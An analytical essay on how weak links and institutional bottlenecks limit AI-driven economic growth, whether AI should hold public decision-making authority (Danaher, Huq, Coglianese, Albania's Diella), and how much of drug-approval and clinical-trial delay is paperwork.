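Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ < 1

The symbol σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. An office can replace phone calls with emails, so those two tasks have a high elasticity, but it can't make up for a missing signature by sending more emails. When σ is below one, every task is essential, and total output can never exceed the output of the scarcest task.

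With two tasks and σ = 1/2, both exponents equal −1, and the formula becomes Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂). In this example, AI improves the first task while people do the second as before.

| Output of task 1 | Output of task 2 | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 20 | 10 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 9.1 |
| Infinite | 10 | 10 |

The units are arbitrary, so only the changes matter. Making the first task, which is half of the work, infinitely productive doubles total output, and most of that gain arrives by the time the task is ten times as productive. If σ were 2, so that the first task could substitute for the second, infinite output of the first would make total output infinite too.

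The doubling is the same answer that Amdahl's law gives when half of a process takes no time. With σ at 1/2 the two formulas match, except that a task's share of total cost takes the place of its share of total time. Jones and Tonetti give the general version. If tasks that make up a share s of all costs become infinitely productive, total output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software accounts for about 2 per cent of the American economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2 per cent if σ is 1/2. The two economists prefer a value of 0.3, which makes the gain smaller still. They also consider a case in which machines do half of all paid labour, or about a third of the economy, with infinite productivity. The economy then grows by only 18 per cent in total if σ is 0.3, but by 50 per cent if it is 1/2, and it more than triples if σ is 3/4. Whether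 superhuman office work would be a modest improvement or a revolution therefore depends on σ.

Jones and Tonetti's evidence that weak links matter comes from American history. They estimate that if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while the machines they already had kept improving, the United States would have lost 87 per cent of its productivity growth up to 2023. The figure deserves some caution, because they measured how many tasks businesses automated each year by asking ChatGPT, a step they call heroic. With less favourable assumptions about σ, the loss falls to 57 per cent.

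The two economists also simulate the future. If AI continues the historical pattern of private business, incomes in 2060 are only 13 per cent higher than they would be at today's growth rate. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and explodes around 2060, when machines take over the last human tasks. The explosion doesn't happen if any task stays human permanently. If people kept 5 per cent of tasks forever and machines did the rest with infinite productivity, output would rise to about 3.6 times its starting level at a σ of 0.3, and then grow only as fast as people get better at their remaining tasks.

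Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may go on doing some tasks for decades, such as running a kindergarten class or helping an elderly patient with dementia who is confused at night. Machines can't yet do these well. A building permit is a different kind of weak link, because software could print one today but it would have no legal force. The formula treats both cases alike because it only requires that a task's output stay low. But while engineers can remove the first kind, removing the second requires someone with authority to change the rule.

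### Research and physical work

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones applies similar reasoning to laboratories. About a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. If everything in that third became infinitely productive, research would go 2.25 times as fast, assuming moderately strong bottlenecks. If AI could do only half of the work in that third, because telescopes and particle accelerators do the rest, research would go 1.44 times as fast. The gains are much larger when AI also takes over researchers' tasks. Infinitely capable AI that did a quarter of those tasks would make research at most four times as fast, and AI that did 90 per cent would make it up to 225 times as fast.

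His laboratory gains more than the earlier formula predicts because it can move its money. Once the machine tasks cost nothing, the whole budget goes to the human ones, so the lab can hire more people for the work that holds it back. The formula gives a gain of 1.5 times when machines take over a third of costs, and moving the money raises that to 2.25 times. Public bodies often can't do the same; a court that saves money on typing, for example, usually can't spend it on another judge.

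Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, distinguish intelligence work from physical work. They assume that AI may replace people in every task that can be done remotely, which could be a large share, since 60 per cent of workers could work remotely at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic. Even then, the gains level off if the physical side doesn't keep up. AI might write better teaching materials, but a teacher still has to deliver them in a working classroom. They also class live courtroom advocacy as physical, because it takes place in a courtroom.

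Their model is about bodies and machines, so good robots would loosen the limit it describes. It gives less support to Cowen's example of a faculty committee, whose members could all meet online. People who cite the weak-link papers as evidence that institutions will hold AI back are applying a general result about scarce inputs. The papers show that such a limit is possible and how tight it could be, but none measures how much of it comes from committees and regulators.

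Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its dangers sooner. Faster growth requires machines to take over the vast majority of the links, whereas someone who wants to do harm needs to break only one. An AI that was superhuman only at programming would do little for the economy as a whole, but a criminal could use it to attack the financial system.

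### What happened when coding got faster

Software companies offer an early test, because coding is one of the things today's AI does best. A July 2026 study by He and colleagues reported on 802 developers whose pull requests had reached 2.09 times baseline. A pull request is a bundle of changes that a programmer asks colleagues to accept into the shared code. The study shows that AI use can accompany a large rise in the work people submit to an organisation. The rise in pull requests alone doesn't measure how much more the organisation finished, because someone else still has to decide whether to accept each one.

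In September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases, the versions that developers publish for others to use, by only 30 per cent. If every release takes a fixed amount of coding followed by other steps that AI doesn't speed up, Amdahl's law implies that coding took about 36 per cent of the original time, since making that part 2.8 times as fast makes the whole 1.3 times as fast. This is a rough estimate, and the true share could well be different because 180 per cent is the top of a range.

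A weak link would produce the gap between the two figures, but we can't tell from the gap which link is weak. Testing might have taken up the time, or managers might have been slow to decide what to publish. Developers may also have written code that was never worth releasing, or started projects because starting had become easier. Only some of these are institutional delays in the sense disputed here. Software companies can also fix such delays themselves, as Anthropic did with its automated code reviewer. So the 30 per cent may rise as firms reorganise, and it is very weak evidence about courts or planning offices.

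### How long a weak link lasts

Most replies to the economists are about timing. A weak link holds back the rest only while AI cannot do that task, and the optimists expect AI to learn the remaining tasks soon. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously they take weak links. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post about Charles Jones's work, Bayesian Investor accepts much of Jones's analysis but expects automation to come earlier. Mainly for that reason, the post forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in Jones's fastest scenario. A model by Davidson and colleagues, summarised in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), also allows growth to explode despite bottlenecks if machines take over tasks fast enough.

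Carl Shulman makes the case in more detail in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. He says that economists who raise cost disease often assume that AI will fail at some job, such as management or marketing. He argues that people learn these jobs, so AI that can learn whatever people can learn will do them too. He reports that some economists changed their minds considerably once they took this premise seriously.

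Shulman also points out that agriculture was once most of the economy. When machines transformed it, its share of spending collapsed, as cost disease predicts, but people became far richer. He then imagines that AI can't improve a sector that makes up 1 per cent of the economy. By the time everything else has become so cheap that this sector accounts for 99 per cent of spending, people must be consuming perhaps a hundred times as much as before.

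The weak-link formula gives Shulman's hundredfold rise in output if the other 99 per cent of the economy becomes infinitely productive and σ is 1/2. With σ at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, output would rise only about sevenfold. Shulman acknowledges that the answer depends on how well goods substitute for one another, but thinks the values needed to rule out enormous growth are implausible. Even a sevenfold rise would be far larger than anything Cowen predicts.

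A weak spot in Cowen's reasoning is his claim that more intelligence soon loses its value, which comes close to assuming that the world has a fixed amount of thinking to do. Economists reject the same assumption about labour, because new workers create new demand and find new things to do. When Patel asked what would happen if the world's population doubled, Cowen wasn't sure that growth would noticeably change, yet he agreed that a world with a tenth of today's people could not sustain today's economy. He defended the asymmetry by comparing it to companies, which often collapse when they shrink but don't triple their success when they triple in size. The asymmetry may be real, but much of his forecast depends on this analogy.

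He also mentions energy as a bottleneck, but it fits his forecast poorly. Electricity runs short only when AI is already doing an enormous amount of work, so the economy would probably have grown quickly before hitting this limit.

Patel's best historical counterexample was China, whose economy grew by around 10 per cent a year for decades after Deng Xiaoping took power. Patel granted that China was catching up with richer countries, and Cowen answered that it had started from an income of about $200 a head. Cowen's reply is fair, because such a poor country could copy existing technologies, but advanced AI might give every country new inventions to catch up with. The example also helps Cowen's case, though neither man said so, because the knowledge had been available abroad for years before Deng, and growth took off when the government changed its policies.

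When Rob Wiblin interviewed Shulman, he suggested that companies might keep human chief executives, who would slow everything to the speed of their own decisions. Shulman replied that managers are expensive and their decisions are valuable, so management is one of the most profitable places to use AI. If a law required a human decision, a person could sign whatever the AI adviser recommended, much as chief executives and politicians already sign memos their subordinates wrote. If the law still greatly reduced output, businesses would press for its repeal. Wiblin added that the change could come suddenly. People now have to work out how to fit AI into each organisation, but once AI can do that too, adoption will no longer have to wait for people to learn.

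This argument is persuasive for companies with competitors, but one of Shulman's own examples is evidence against it for public institutions. He notes that homes in New York and San Francisco sell for several times what they cost to build because the law forbids so much building. Anyone who got those rules changed could make a fortune, yet the rules remain. A large potential profit doesn't reliably remove a veto, since the people who hold the veto may not receive the money or may care more about keeping the view from their homes.

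He replies that other places, such as China and Dubai, do allow building at incredible speed. A country that refuses to let AI transform its economy might also fall so far behind its rivals that it can no longer protect itself. That prospect would frighten a national government much more than any business lobby could. It would have less effect on the residents of Fukuyama's city, who can want their country to keep up and still refuse to pay more for water.

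## Whether AI should hold public authority

The residents of Fukuyama's city have the right to vote down higher water charges, even if they are wrong to do so. An AI that could work out the correct charge would not gain the right to impose it. This objection is different from Cowen's, and better technology doesn't answer it. To separate the two, suppose that an AI rules on permits, benefits and budgets at least as well as a capable official. Actual systems may not meet that standard, but if one did, should its decisions bind people who disagree with them?

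### What a machine could do better

Amodei writes that legislators want impartial rules but can't foresee every case, so they use phrases like "cruel and unusual punishment" and leave biased people to interpret them. He says attempts to make the law fully mechanical have failed because life is too messy for formulas. He argues that AI is the first technology that can make "broad, fuzzy judgements in a repeatable and mechanical way".

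Repeatability matters because fairness partly means deciding similar cases the same way. Suppose an official refuses a disability allowance to Mr Kaya and grants one to Mr King, whose file is very similar. Nobody can find out whether the name made the difference, because the official can't decide the case afresh. An auditor could give an AI system Mr Kaya's file a thousand times under a thousand names. If the answers changed with the name, engineers could correct the fault for every later applicant. The agency would have to keep the system unchanged during the test. Any mistake that remained would recur in every similar case, whereas a hundred officials would not all make the same one.

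Software also doesn't get tired, has no relatives to favour and can serve people at any hour. Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) reports that Edi Rama, Albania's prime minister, told the *New York Times* in January 2026 that technology has no friends and accepts no coffee, whereas Albania is "a country of cousins". Amodei says an AI could help each person claim everything the law entitles them to. That would be a great improvement on many benefit offices, and the AI would need no public authority, because it would work for the claimant.

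Amodei thinks AI could at least help judges, though he doesn't propose that it replace them. His "AI finance ministers" for poor countries would have more power, because they would set a few policies, such as those that promote exports. He also thinks governments should keep control of economic policy. The two ideas are consistent only if a human government sets the ministers' aims and can overrule them. He leaves open how to persuade governments to adopt such systems while respecting their right to govern themselves.

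### Good results and fair procedures

Legitimacy is what makes a decision rightfully binding on people who disagree with it. For example, a candidate who concedes an election thinks the winner's policies are wrong but accepts the winner's right to carry them out.

Philosophers disagree about what makes a decision procedure legitimate. Some think only its results matter, such as whether it reduces crime or makes people better off. Others doubt that anyone can know the best result in advance, and look instead at whether the people affected can understand the process and contribute to it. Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* combines the two views because each alone permits things that few would accept. A court judged only by its results could treat witnesses cruelly whenever that made its verdicts more accurate, while a respectful process that plainly led to disaster would be beyond criticism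 if only procedure counted.

An AI that decides well passes the test of results by assumption. Danaher's objection concerns procedure, and he models it on an argument about rule by experts from another philosopher, David Estlund. If good results make decisions legitimate, and some people know better than others how to achieve them, it seems to follow that those people should rule. Estlund rejects this conclusion because a government owes its citizens reasons that they can understand and accept. Danaher puts algorithms in the place of the experts. He uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms shape and limit how people take part in decisions. His argument runs as follows:

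1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both.
3. So this reliance threatens legitimacy.

Danaher uses an Amazon warehouse as an illustration. Warehouses traditionally keep similar goods together, so anyone looking for a book can go to where the books are. Amazon's software assigns each item to whatever shelf has space, and workers need its directions to find the item again. Everyone understands the purpose of this method, and it wastes less, but nobody can follow how it works or get around the building without the software. Danaher fears that a series of sensible steps will leave public administration just as dependent on systems that nobody can follow.

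Danaher doesn't think that knowing the purpose is enough. If software picks taxpayers for an audit, he argues, citizens must be able to examine and challenge the factors it uses, though not every detail. Much of what governments already do would fail this demanding test. Few taxpayers, for example, know how human inspectors choose their targets, and tax offices have good reason to keep this secret, since evaders would use the information.

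Danaher also accepts that algorithms can make a procedure fairer. He discusses the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's argument that automation protects minorities by limiting officials' discretion. Zarsky suspects that some people in the majority dislike automation because they expect human officials to be biased in their favour. Danaher doesn't endorse Zarsky's argument, because programmers can build the same biases into software. But he concludes that societies must weigh the losses in understanding and participation against the gains. He therefore looks for ways to keep people involved, such as human review, rather than recommending that societies dismantle these systems. He doubts that any one of these measures would be enough.

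### When the AI can explain itself

Danaher gives three reasons why people can't follow algorithms: companies and governments keep them secret, machine learning produces rules that even the programmers can't easily interpret, and many programs interact. Secrecy is a legal choice that legislators could reverse. An advanced AI might overcome much of the rest by answering a refused applicant's questions for as long as she liked, in her own language, a service few human offices match.

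The explanation would have to be true, though. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to have AI draft rulings in disputes over unemployment benefits. The software would read the hearing transcript and the evidence and recommend a result, which a human referee would sign or revise. The aim was to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. The reasons in the ruling might not be what produced the recommendation, and a referee who spends five minutes on a case has hardly reasoned through it either. Judges also sign opinions that their clerks wrote, so reasons written by someone else aren't necessarily worthless. But a fluent justification made up afterwards could mislead an applicant more than no explanation would, because she would spend her appeal attacking the wrong point.

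How much truthful explanations would help depends on why opacity is bad. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, a reply to Danaher, argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to breaches of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public. An unexplained refusal, for example, may leave someone unable to appeal. If this is right, truthful explanations and a working appeals process would answer most of the complaint about opacity.

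Honest explanations wouldn't answer the complaint about participation. In the hypothetical building permit case, the neighbours get a hearing. An AI might predict each neighbour's objections, weigh them properly, skip the hearing and then explain all of this honestly. A neighbour could follow the whole decision, and it might be the same one the council would have reached after listening to her, but she would still have had no part in it.

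How much people lose by having no part in a decision depends on what the AI is deciding. Someone renewing a passport would find taking part a nuisance. The loss is serious when the AI decides how many homes a valley should take, because that is a choice about what kind of place the residents will live in. In *The Automated State*, the law professor Engstrom (2024) lists AI's inability to engage in "democratic reason-giving" among critics' worries. Language models have already gone a long way towards removing this worry if reason-giving means producing reasons, but no improvement in the software will help if it means that people owe their reasons to one another as fellow citizens.

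### Expertise that the agency no longer has

In *The Automated Administrative State*, the American law professors Calo and Citron (2021) also object that an agency undermines the justification for its power when it hands its decisions to software it doesn't understand. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws, yet agencies make many binding rules and decisions. The usual defence is that the world is too complicated for legislators, while agencies have expertise and can adapt.

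Their main example is Arkansas, which in 2016 stopped sending nurses to assess how much home care disabled people needed and used an algorithm instead. The algorithm cut an amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". In court, officials admitted they didn't know how the system worked. The officials and the vendors blamed each other.

A better algorithm would have spared the amputee, so the case is weak evidence against an AI that decides well. Calo and Citron's example from Colorado is harder to dismiss. The state's benefits software applied more than 900 rules that had never gone through the public consultation required for new regulations. One required staff to ask applicants whether they were beggars. The programmers had no authority to make these rules, and would have had none even if every rule had been wise.

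A really good AI would bring expertise back into the process, but that expertise would belong to the software, and perhaps to the company that sells it. Calo and Citron point out that Congress could hire a software vendor as easily as an agency can, and would then not need the agency. So the agency's own claim to power weakens as the AI improves. I don't think this has to be bad for democracy. Legislators with capable AI could write more detailed laws and leave less to officials, which would bring decisions closer to the voters, provided the legislators understood what they were passing.

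Calo and Citron want agencies to choose tools that add to their expertise, and they don't want to ban the technology. The cases they rely on come from lawsuits, and they acknowledge that these are probably among the worst.

### A right to a human decision

Some people think that individuals should be able to insist on a human decision-maker. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a version of this right, which is the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if the effects are legal or similarly significant. Whether people have a moral claim to a human decision-maker is a separate question from how well the law works.

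In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) considers four possible moral justifications for such a right. It might make decisions more accurate, protect people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, spare them decisions that are badly reasoned or ignore their individual circumstances, or prevent wider harm to society. Huq concludes that none of the four supports a general right.

Accuracy cannot justify a right to a human decision once the machine makes fewer mistakes, because the right would then entitle people to a worse decision. Huq gives the example of Flint, Michigan, which had a very effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city went back to human judgement and found far fewer defective pipes.

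The interest in reasons is also a weak argument for a right to a human decision, because governments often give none. Police officers stop people in the street and the US Supreme Court declines to hear appeals without explaining why. Huq also thinks that human and machine decisions differ less than they seem to. People design the system and choose its data, so the dispute is largely about when they take part. He instead proposes a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one from a system that respects due process, privacy and equality.

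Huq challenges what may seem the strongest argument for requiring a human decision-maker, that people's dignity depends on it. A hurried official may air your failings in public and rule against you out of dislike, and an impersonal machine would do neither. Cary Coglianese, an expert on regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, quotes this answer at length in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*. He adds that eBay's automated system for settling disputes works so well that customers who have used it are more likely to return than those who never had a dispute. That result may not carry over to agencies such as the tax office, because people can't go elsewhere as eBay's customers can.

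Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object to arguments that start from how badly people make decisions. Decisions about human beings, they argue, involve special emotional and moral considerations. Their argument is most convincing where mercy is part of the job. A judge sentencing a mother of three is supposed to feel how serious the decision is, and some defendants may reasonably want to be sentenced by someone who can feel that.

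Huq partly avoids this problem by limiting the decisions he considers. He thinks machine decisions suit large numbers of similar cases with plenty of past data, such as benefits, hiring and bail, and he leaves out many matters that courts now settle by trial. But he bases this limit on what the technology can do. An advanced AI could hear a unique case with no precedent, so on his reasoning fewer decisions would be reserved for people as the machines improved. Anyone who wants to reserve some decisions for people permanently needs a moral reason that doesn't depend on the machines' weaknesses.

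Such a right could also come about without a conclusive philosophical argument. Shany (2023) examines how advocates have justified new human rights and finds that broad political support matters alongside moral argument. The legal scholar Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, shares much of Huq's scepticism. He concludes that the existing right has failed in all its purposes, from accuracy to dignity, and that the law should find other ways to foster human agency. An applicant gains very little from a clerk who cannot change a decision, but may benefit from a real chance to contest it, whether a person or an AI made it.

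### Coglianese's comparison with human agencies

Coglianese (2021) makes the best general reply to the critics. Human agencies are opaque too, and their unelected staff already govern by applying rules under powers that a legislature has delegated to them. *Administrative Law in the Automated State* argues that responsible automation would advance the values that administrative law already protects. It suggests that algorithms might be "more faithful agents of democratic institutions" because of their mathematical properties. Coglianese's main reservation is that an automated state may lack empathy, although he doesn't think existing bureaucracies have much of it.

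The comparison is fair. When an official wrongly refuses someone a benefit, a supervisor can discipline her and a minister may have to answer for it in parliament. Schmitz and Bryson argue that this works because people mind losing money, rank or liberty, whereas software doesn't. They use "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility is lost between the staff and the system, as it was in Arkansas. They blame this on the design of the organisation, not on AI as such, and an agency could avoid it by making a named person responsible for each system. That person would need the power to change or stop the system, or she would be blamed for errors she couldn't prevent.

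Voters cannot dismiss clerks or software, but they can dismiss the government that uses them. Coglianese is therefore right that little changes when AI decides individual cases. More changes when AI sets policy, because if every government carries out whatever the AI recommends, a new government will do the same as the old one. Elections serve their purpose only if the winners can reject the AI's recommendations and sometimes do.

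The aims of public policy also have to be open to change. When a legislature amends a law, thousands of officials must learn the new rule, and some will delay applying it. Software could apply it everywhere overnight, which supports Coglianese's claim about faithful agents. But the agency would need enough control over the system to change it. Schmitz and Bryson warn that a supplier could go bankrupt or lose interest in the product, and that a system a government can't do without becomes a means of blackmail. An aim that a model has picked up in training may also be hard for even its makers to find, whereas anyone can read a statute.

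So Coglianese's reply works well for AI that applies rules somebody else has made and can change, but it doesn't support letting AI make the rules.

### The calculation problem

An AI that sets policy might also face a limit on what it can know. Amodei's doubt that an AI could plan a whole economy concerns the "socialist calculation problem". The problem dates from 1920, when the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist state could not plan an economy rationally. If the state owns all the steel and factories, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market prices. Without prices, planners can't tell whether a tonne of steel is worth more in a railway or a hospital.

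His student and colleague Friedrich Hayek turned this into an argument about knowledge. The knowledge planners need is scattered among millions of people. A baker knows that her regulars are tiring of white bread, and a builder knows which brick supplier is about to go bankrupt. Prices let others act on such facts without learning them. If the supplier fails, bricks cost more, and other builders use fewer of them without needing to know why.

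Some of this knowledge doesn't exist until people choose. A tenant may not know how much a shorter commute is worth to her until she has to give up a second bedroom for it. A planner can't collect that information beforehand, even with a faster computer.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange defended planning in the 1960s by arguing that a computer could solve the planners' equations in under a second. Since the 1990s, Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell have argued that modern machines can handle the calculations for a whole economy. These arguments address the arithmetic but assume that the planners have the right data. Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski defend planning by pointing to Walmart, which plans on an enormous scale inside the company. But Walmart buys and sells at market prices, and it can learn from losses when its plans are wrong.

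Advanced AI allows a stronger reply. It could gather far more of the scattered facts than Hayek imagined, from sales records, sensors and conversations with millions of people, and it could predict what the tenant would choose before she knows. I find this persuasive about the baker and less so about the tenant. The AI has to learn from people's choices, and if the plan replaces those choices, its predictions will gradually go out of date. Each person might instead have an AI agent that bargains on their behalf with a real budget, but that would be a market again. Other AI systems throughout the economy would also be inventing products and changing their plans, so the planner's task would grow along with its abilities.

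Amodei's finance ministers largely avoid the problem, because they would adjust a few policies and leave prices to markets. It matters more for public choices that have no price, like how many homes to build in the valley or how much importance to give a bat roost. People discover what they are willing to give up partly through hearings and elections. If an AI skipped a hearing because it could predict the neighbours' views, it would lose some of the information it needed to keep predicting them. So even someone who cares only about results has a reason to let people take part.

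### Albania's virtual minister

Albania has come closest to giving an AI public office, at least in name. Diella started as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services, where it helped people obtain official documents. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026) recounts that the state's information-technology agency, AKSHI, built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that Diella would join his cabinet and award all public tenders, which he said would make them "100 per cent free of corruption". According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, the government gave no details about human oversight or how it would stop anyone from manipulating the system.

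Diella's title suggests more power than the law gave it. The presidential decree that formed the new government made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. A human therefore answers for Diella, as Schmitz and Bryson would want, and the office gave the software no authority independent of the prime minister.

The first court case over Diella concerned the avatar's face and voice, which are those of the actress Anila Bisha. She had agreed to their use on e-Albania, but her contract ran out at the end of 2025, according to Newsit's *Αγωγή στον Ράμα κάνει η ηθοποιός πίσω από την ψηφιακή «υπουργό»*, and she says she never agreed to play a minister. She is seeking €1 million in damages and says strangers now harass her in the street as if she belonged to the government. Ta Nea reported in March 2026 that a court in Tirana had refused to suspend Diella immediately but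 would hear the case. A government spokeswoman called the claim absurd. Bisha sued the cabinet, Rama, AKSHI and a private company, so humans have to answer her complaint about Diella.

The other problem is corruption, which Diella was supposed to end. By Diella's first anniversary, investigators were looking into an alleged scheme to rig tenders at AKSHI, the agency that built it, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). The journalist Sula (2026) goes further in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calling the virtual minister a smokescreen for the theft of public money. Neither a critic's accusation nor an investigation proves wrongdoing. But tenders could still be rigged even if the software judging them can't be bribed, because somebody writes the specifications and decides what counts as a good bid,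 and a company could influence that person instead.

Rama was still promoting Diella on 25 September 2026, when he presented it to the United Nations General Assembly as a way to make services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). That promise is much less specific than the promise that Diella would award every tender.

### AI agents in the Emirates

The United Arab Emirates has focused more on using AI to deliver services than on giving it official titles. The emirate of Abu Dhabi has a digital strategy that aims to make its government the world's first "AI-native" one by 2027. The plan relies on AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps instead of only answering questions. Two partners at the consulting firm Deloitte, interviewed for *How Agentic AI could reshape government services in Abu Dhabi* (Al Hammadi, 2026), said that such agents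 can already gather information from different departments and complete administrative procedures.

Ajman, a smaller emirate, has launched what Gulf News calls the country's first agentic AI service, which renews trade licences. This is more modest than the target. Renewing a licence usually means checking documents and taking a fee, so it raises few of the objections made by Danaher and by Huq's critics.

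The consultants say that officials will go on setting policy and remain accountable, and that people should keep meaningful oversight of the riskier decisions. They also say that governments will need clear rules about what an AI agent may do and when a person must approve it. These are recommendations from a firm that was showing its own AI products to the Abu Dhabi government, so they don't establish who approves what today. Abu Dhabi is also a hereditary monarchy whose residents can't vote the government out, so success there would be weak evidence about whether AI can hold authority in a democracy.

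### What people say they want

If legitimacy depends partly on what the governed will accept, their opinions matter. In the best-known survey, IE University in Madrid asked people in 11 countries in 2021 about cutting the number of members of their national parliament and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. Among Europeans, 51 per cent were in favour, as were three quarters of Chinese respondents, while 60 per cent of Americans were against.

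The European majority is hard to interpret because the question combines two proposals. Someone who wants fewer politicians might say yes without caring much about what fills the seats. The survey also predates ChatGPT, so most respondents had never had a long conversation with an AI.

Questions about services can mislead in the other direction. Huq mentions a 2018 survey by the consulting firm Accenture in which most patients preferred seeing a doctor in person to virtual care. But virtual care includes video calls with human doctors, so the answer reflects a preference for in-person visits as much as a distrust of machines.

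Huq suspects that the demand for a human decision may be little more than an aesthetic preference that today's children won't share. Coglianese expects that people may one day demand a right to a machine's decision. Both may be right about routine cases, where people often wait a year for an official to decide. A useful survey would ask people whether they would rather have an AI rule on their benefit claim tomorrow, with a right of appeal to a person, or wait a year for an official. It would then ask the same people whether an AI should decide how large the benefit is.

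## How much delay is paperwork: drug trials and building permits

A faster decision-maker shortens a wait only if the decision itself takes time. In the hypothetical building permit, paperwork took a quarter of the wait. Optimists and sceptics both often cite two real processes, the approval of new drugs and the environmental review of American building projects. Enough people have timed these to try to estimate paperwork's share of each.

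### From the laboratory to approval

A new drug goes through laboratory and animal work, then three phases of trials in people. Phase 1 checks safety and dose in a few dozen volunteers. Phase 2 looks for signs of benefit in a few hundred patients, and Phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in many hundreds more. The regulator then reviews the evidence. Sertkaya and Berger (2024), in *Drug Development*, estimated how long each stage lasts for the American market, averaged over 13 areas of medicine. Companies often start one phase before the previous one ends, so the right-hand column uses the paper's method to adjust for the overlap and shows how many months each stage adds to the total time.

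| Stage | Months it lasts | Months it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal work | 31.2 | 31.2 |
| Phase 1 | 27.8 | 16.6 |
| Phase 2 | 34.0 | 27.2 |
| Phase 3 | 38.0 | 25.9 |
| Review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| Total | 147.2 | 117.1 |

The total is just under ten years, about seven of them after the first human test. Other counts are longer, though the shares matter more here than the totals. *Clinical development times for innovative drugs* (Brown, Wobst and colleagues, 2022) found a median of 8.3 years from first human test to approval for drugs the FDA approved between 2010 and 2020.

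The FDA's review, including the months a company spends answering the agency's questions, takes 14 per cent of the 117-month process. If the FDA reviewed every application instantly, the process would take 101 months, which by Amdahl's law is a speed-up of 1.16 times.

Companies would still pay a lot for a faster review. The FDA gives some firms vouchers that cut its target review time from ten months to six, and the firms can sell them. Brown and colleagues note that a voucher has sold for $100 million or more, or nearly $1 million for each day saved. But when they compared approved drugs, priority review shortened the FDA's review by 103 days and had no detectable effect on the total time from first human test to approval. They may have had too few drugs to detect a difference of three months in eight years.

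In June 2025 the FDA gave its staff a language model called Elsa to try to speed up their reading. It summarises reports of side effects and compares drug labels. After a pilot in May, one official said that AI let him do in minutes some review tasks that used to take three days. That is an anecdote about individual tasks, and it is little guide to how long a whole application takes. The median time from submission to approval was 11.7 months in 2024, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA’s Median Review Time Remains Less Than One Year*. If AI saved three days on each of ten tasks, and each task had been holding up the whole review, the median would still be over ten months. FDA employees also told CNN in July 2025 that Elsa had invented studies, so somebody has to check its references.

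Britain has better figures for a narrower task, approving trials before they start. In October 2025 the UK government announced that its medicines regulator had reviewed 99 per cent of applications within the legal deadline and that patients could get promising treatments several weeks sooner. The regulator had also begun to sort applications by risk, a change of procedure that could have saved time without any software.

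### Inside a clinical trial

Before a hospital can give anyone the drug, it has to agree a contract and a budget with the company, and committees have to review the science and the ethics. *Evaluating the impact of delayed study startup on accrual in cancer studies* (Ratnayake, Do and colleagues, 2025) found that this took a median of 171 working days, or about eight months, across 315 trials at the University of Kansas Cancer Center. The figure excludes any time when the sponsor put the trial on hold. Trials from drug companies took 188 days, and trials from national research groups took 89. Some of the national trials may have had part of their review elsewhere, but a gap that wide at one hospital suggests that much of the eight months is avoidable.

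The Kansas trials that took longer to open also tended to recruit less well. Trials that reached at least 70 per cent of their target for patients had taken a median of 140.5 days to open, compared with 187 days for the others. Delay may put patients and doctors off, or the features that make a trial hard to approve may also make it hard to join.

Pivotal cancer trials open their first site sooner in the United States than abroad, but take longer to open the rest. Eight drug companies supplied figures on their trials for Friends of Cancer Research's *Fast to Start, Slow to Scale*. The first American site opened a median of 124 days after the company settled the trial's design, compared with 308 days abroad. Getting three quarters of the American sites open took another 309 days, compared with 34 to 126 in other regions. The companies blamed long budget negotiations, repeated local reviews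 and overstretched hospitals.

Repeated ethics review is the easiest of these to fix. CenterWatch's *Trial Sites Taking a Hard Look at Cutting Down Study Startup Times* describes a Duke University study of nine large heart trials, in which sites that relied on one central ethics board started in a median of 199 days, compared with 287 for sites that used a local board. Hospitals can make this change without AI if they are willing to trust an outside board.

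AI could draft a contract in minutes, but it would help less with the haggling, because the hospital wants more money per patient than the company wants to pay. In a medical device trial at four American children's hospitals, the contract took 41 weeks on average and the budget 36, with some overlap, according to *Navigating the challenges of initiating pediatric device trials*. Britain dealt with the haggling by making a standard contract compulsory, which pharmaphorum's *UK says it has hit target on commercial trial set-up times* lists among several measures. The average time from application to first patient fell from 169 days to 122 in a year. In *Government drives forward its 150-day clinical trial target* (2026), the UK government credits this to less red tape.

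Saving 47 days on one trial is impressive. The same saving on each of three consecutive trials would total 141 days, or about 4 per cent of the whole ten-year process.

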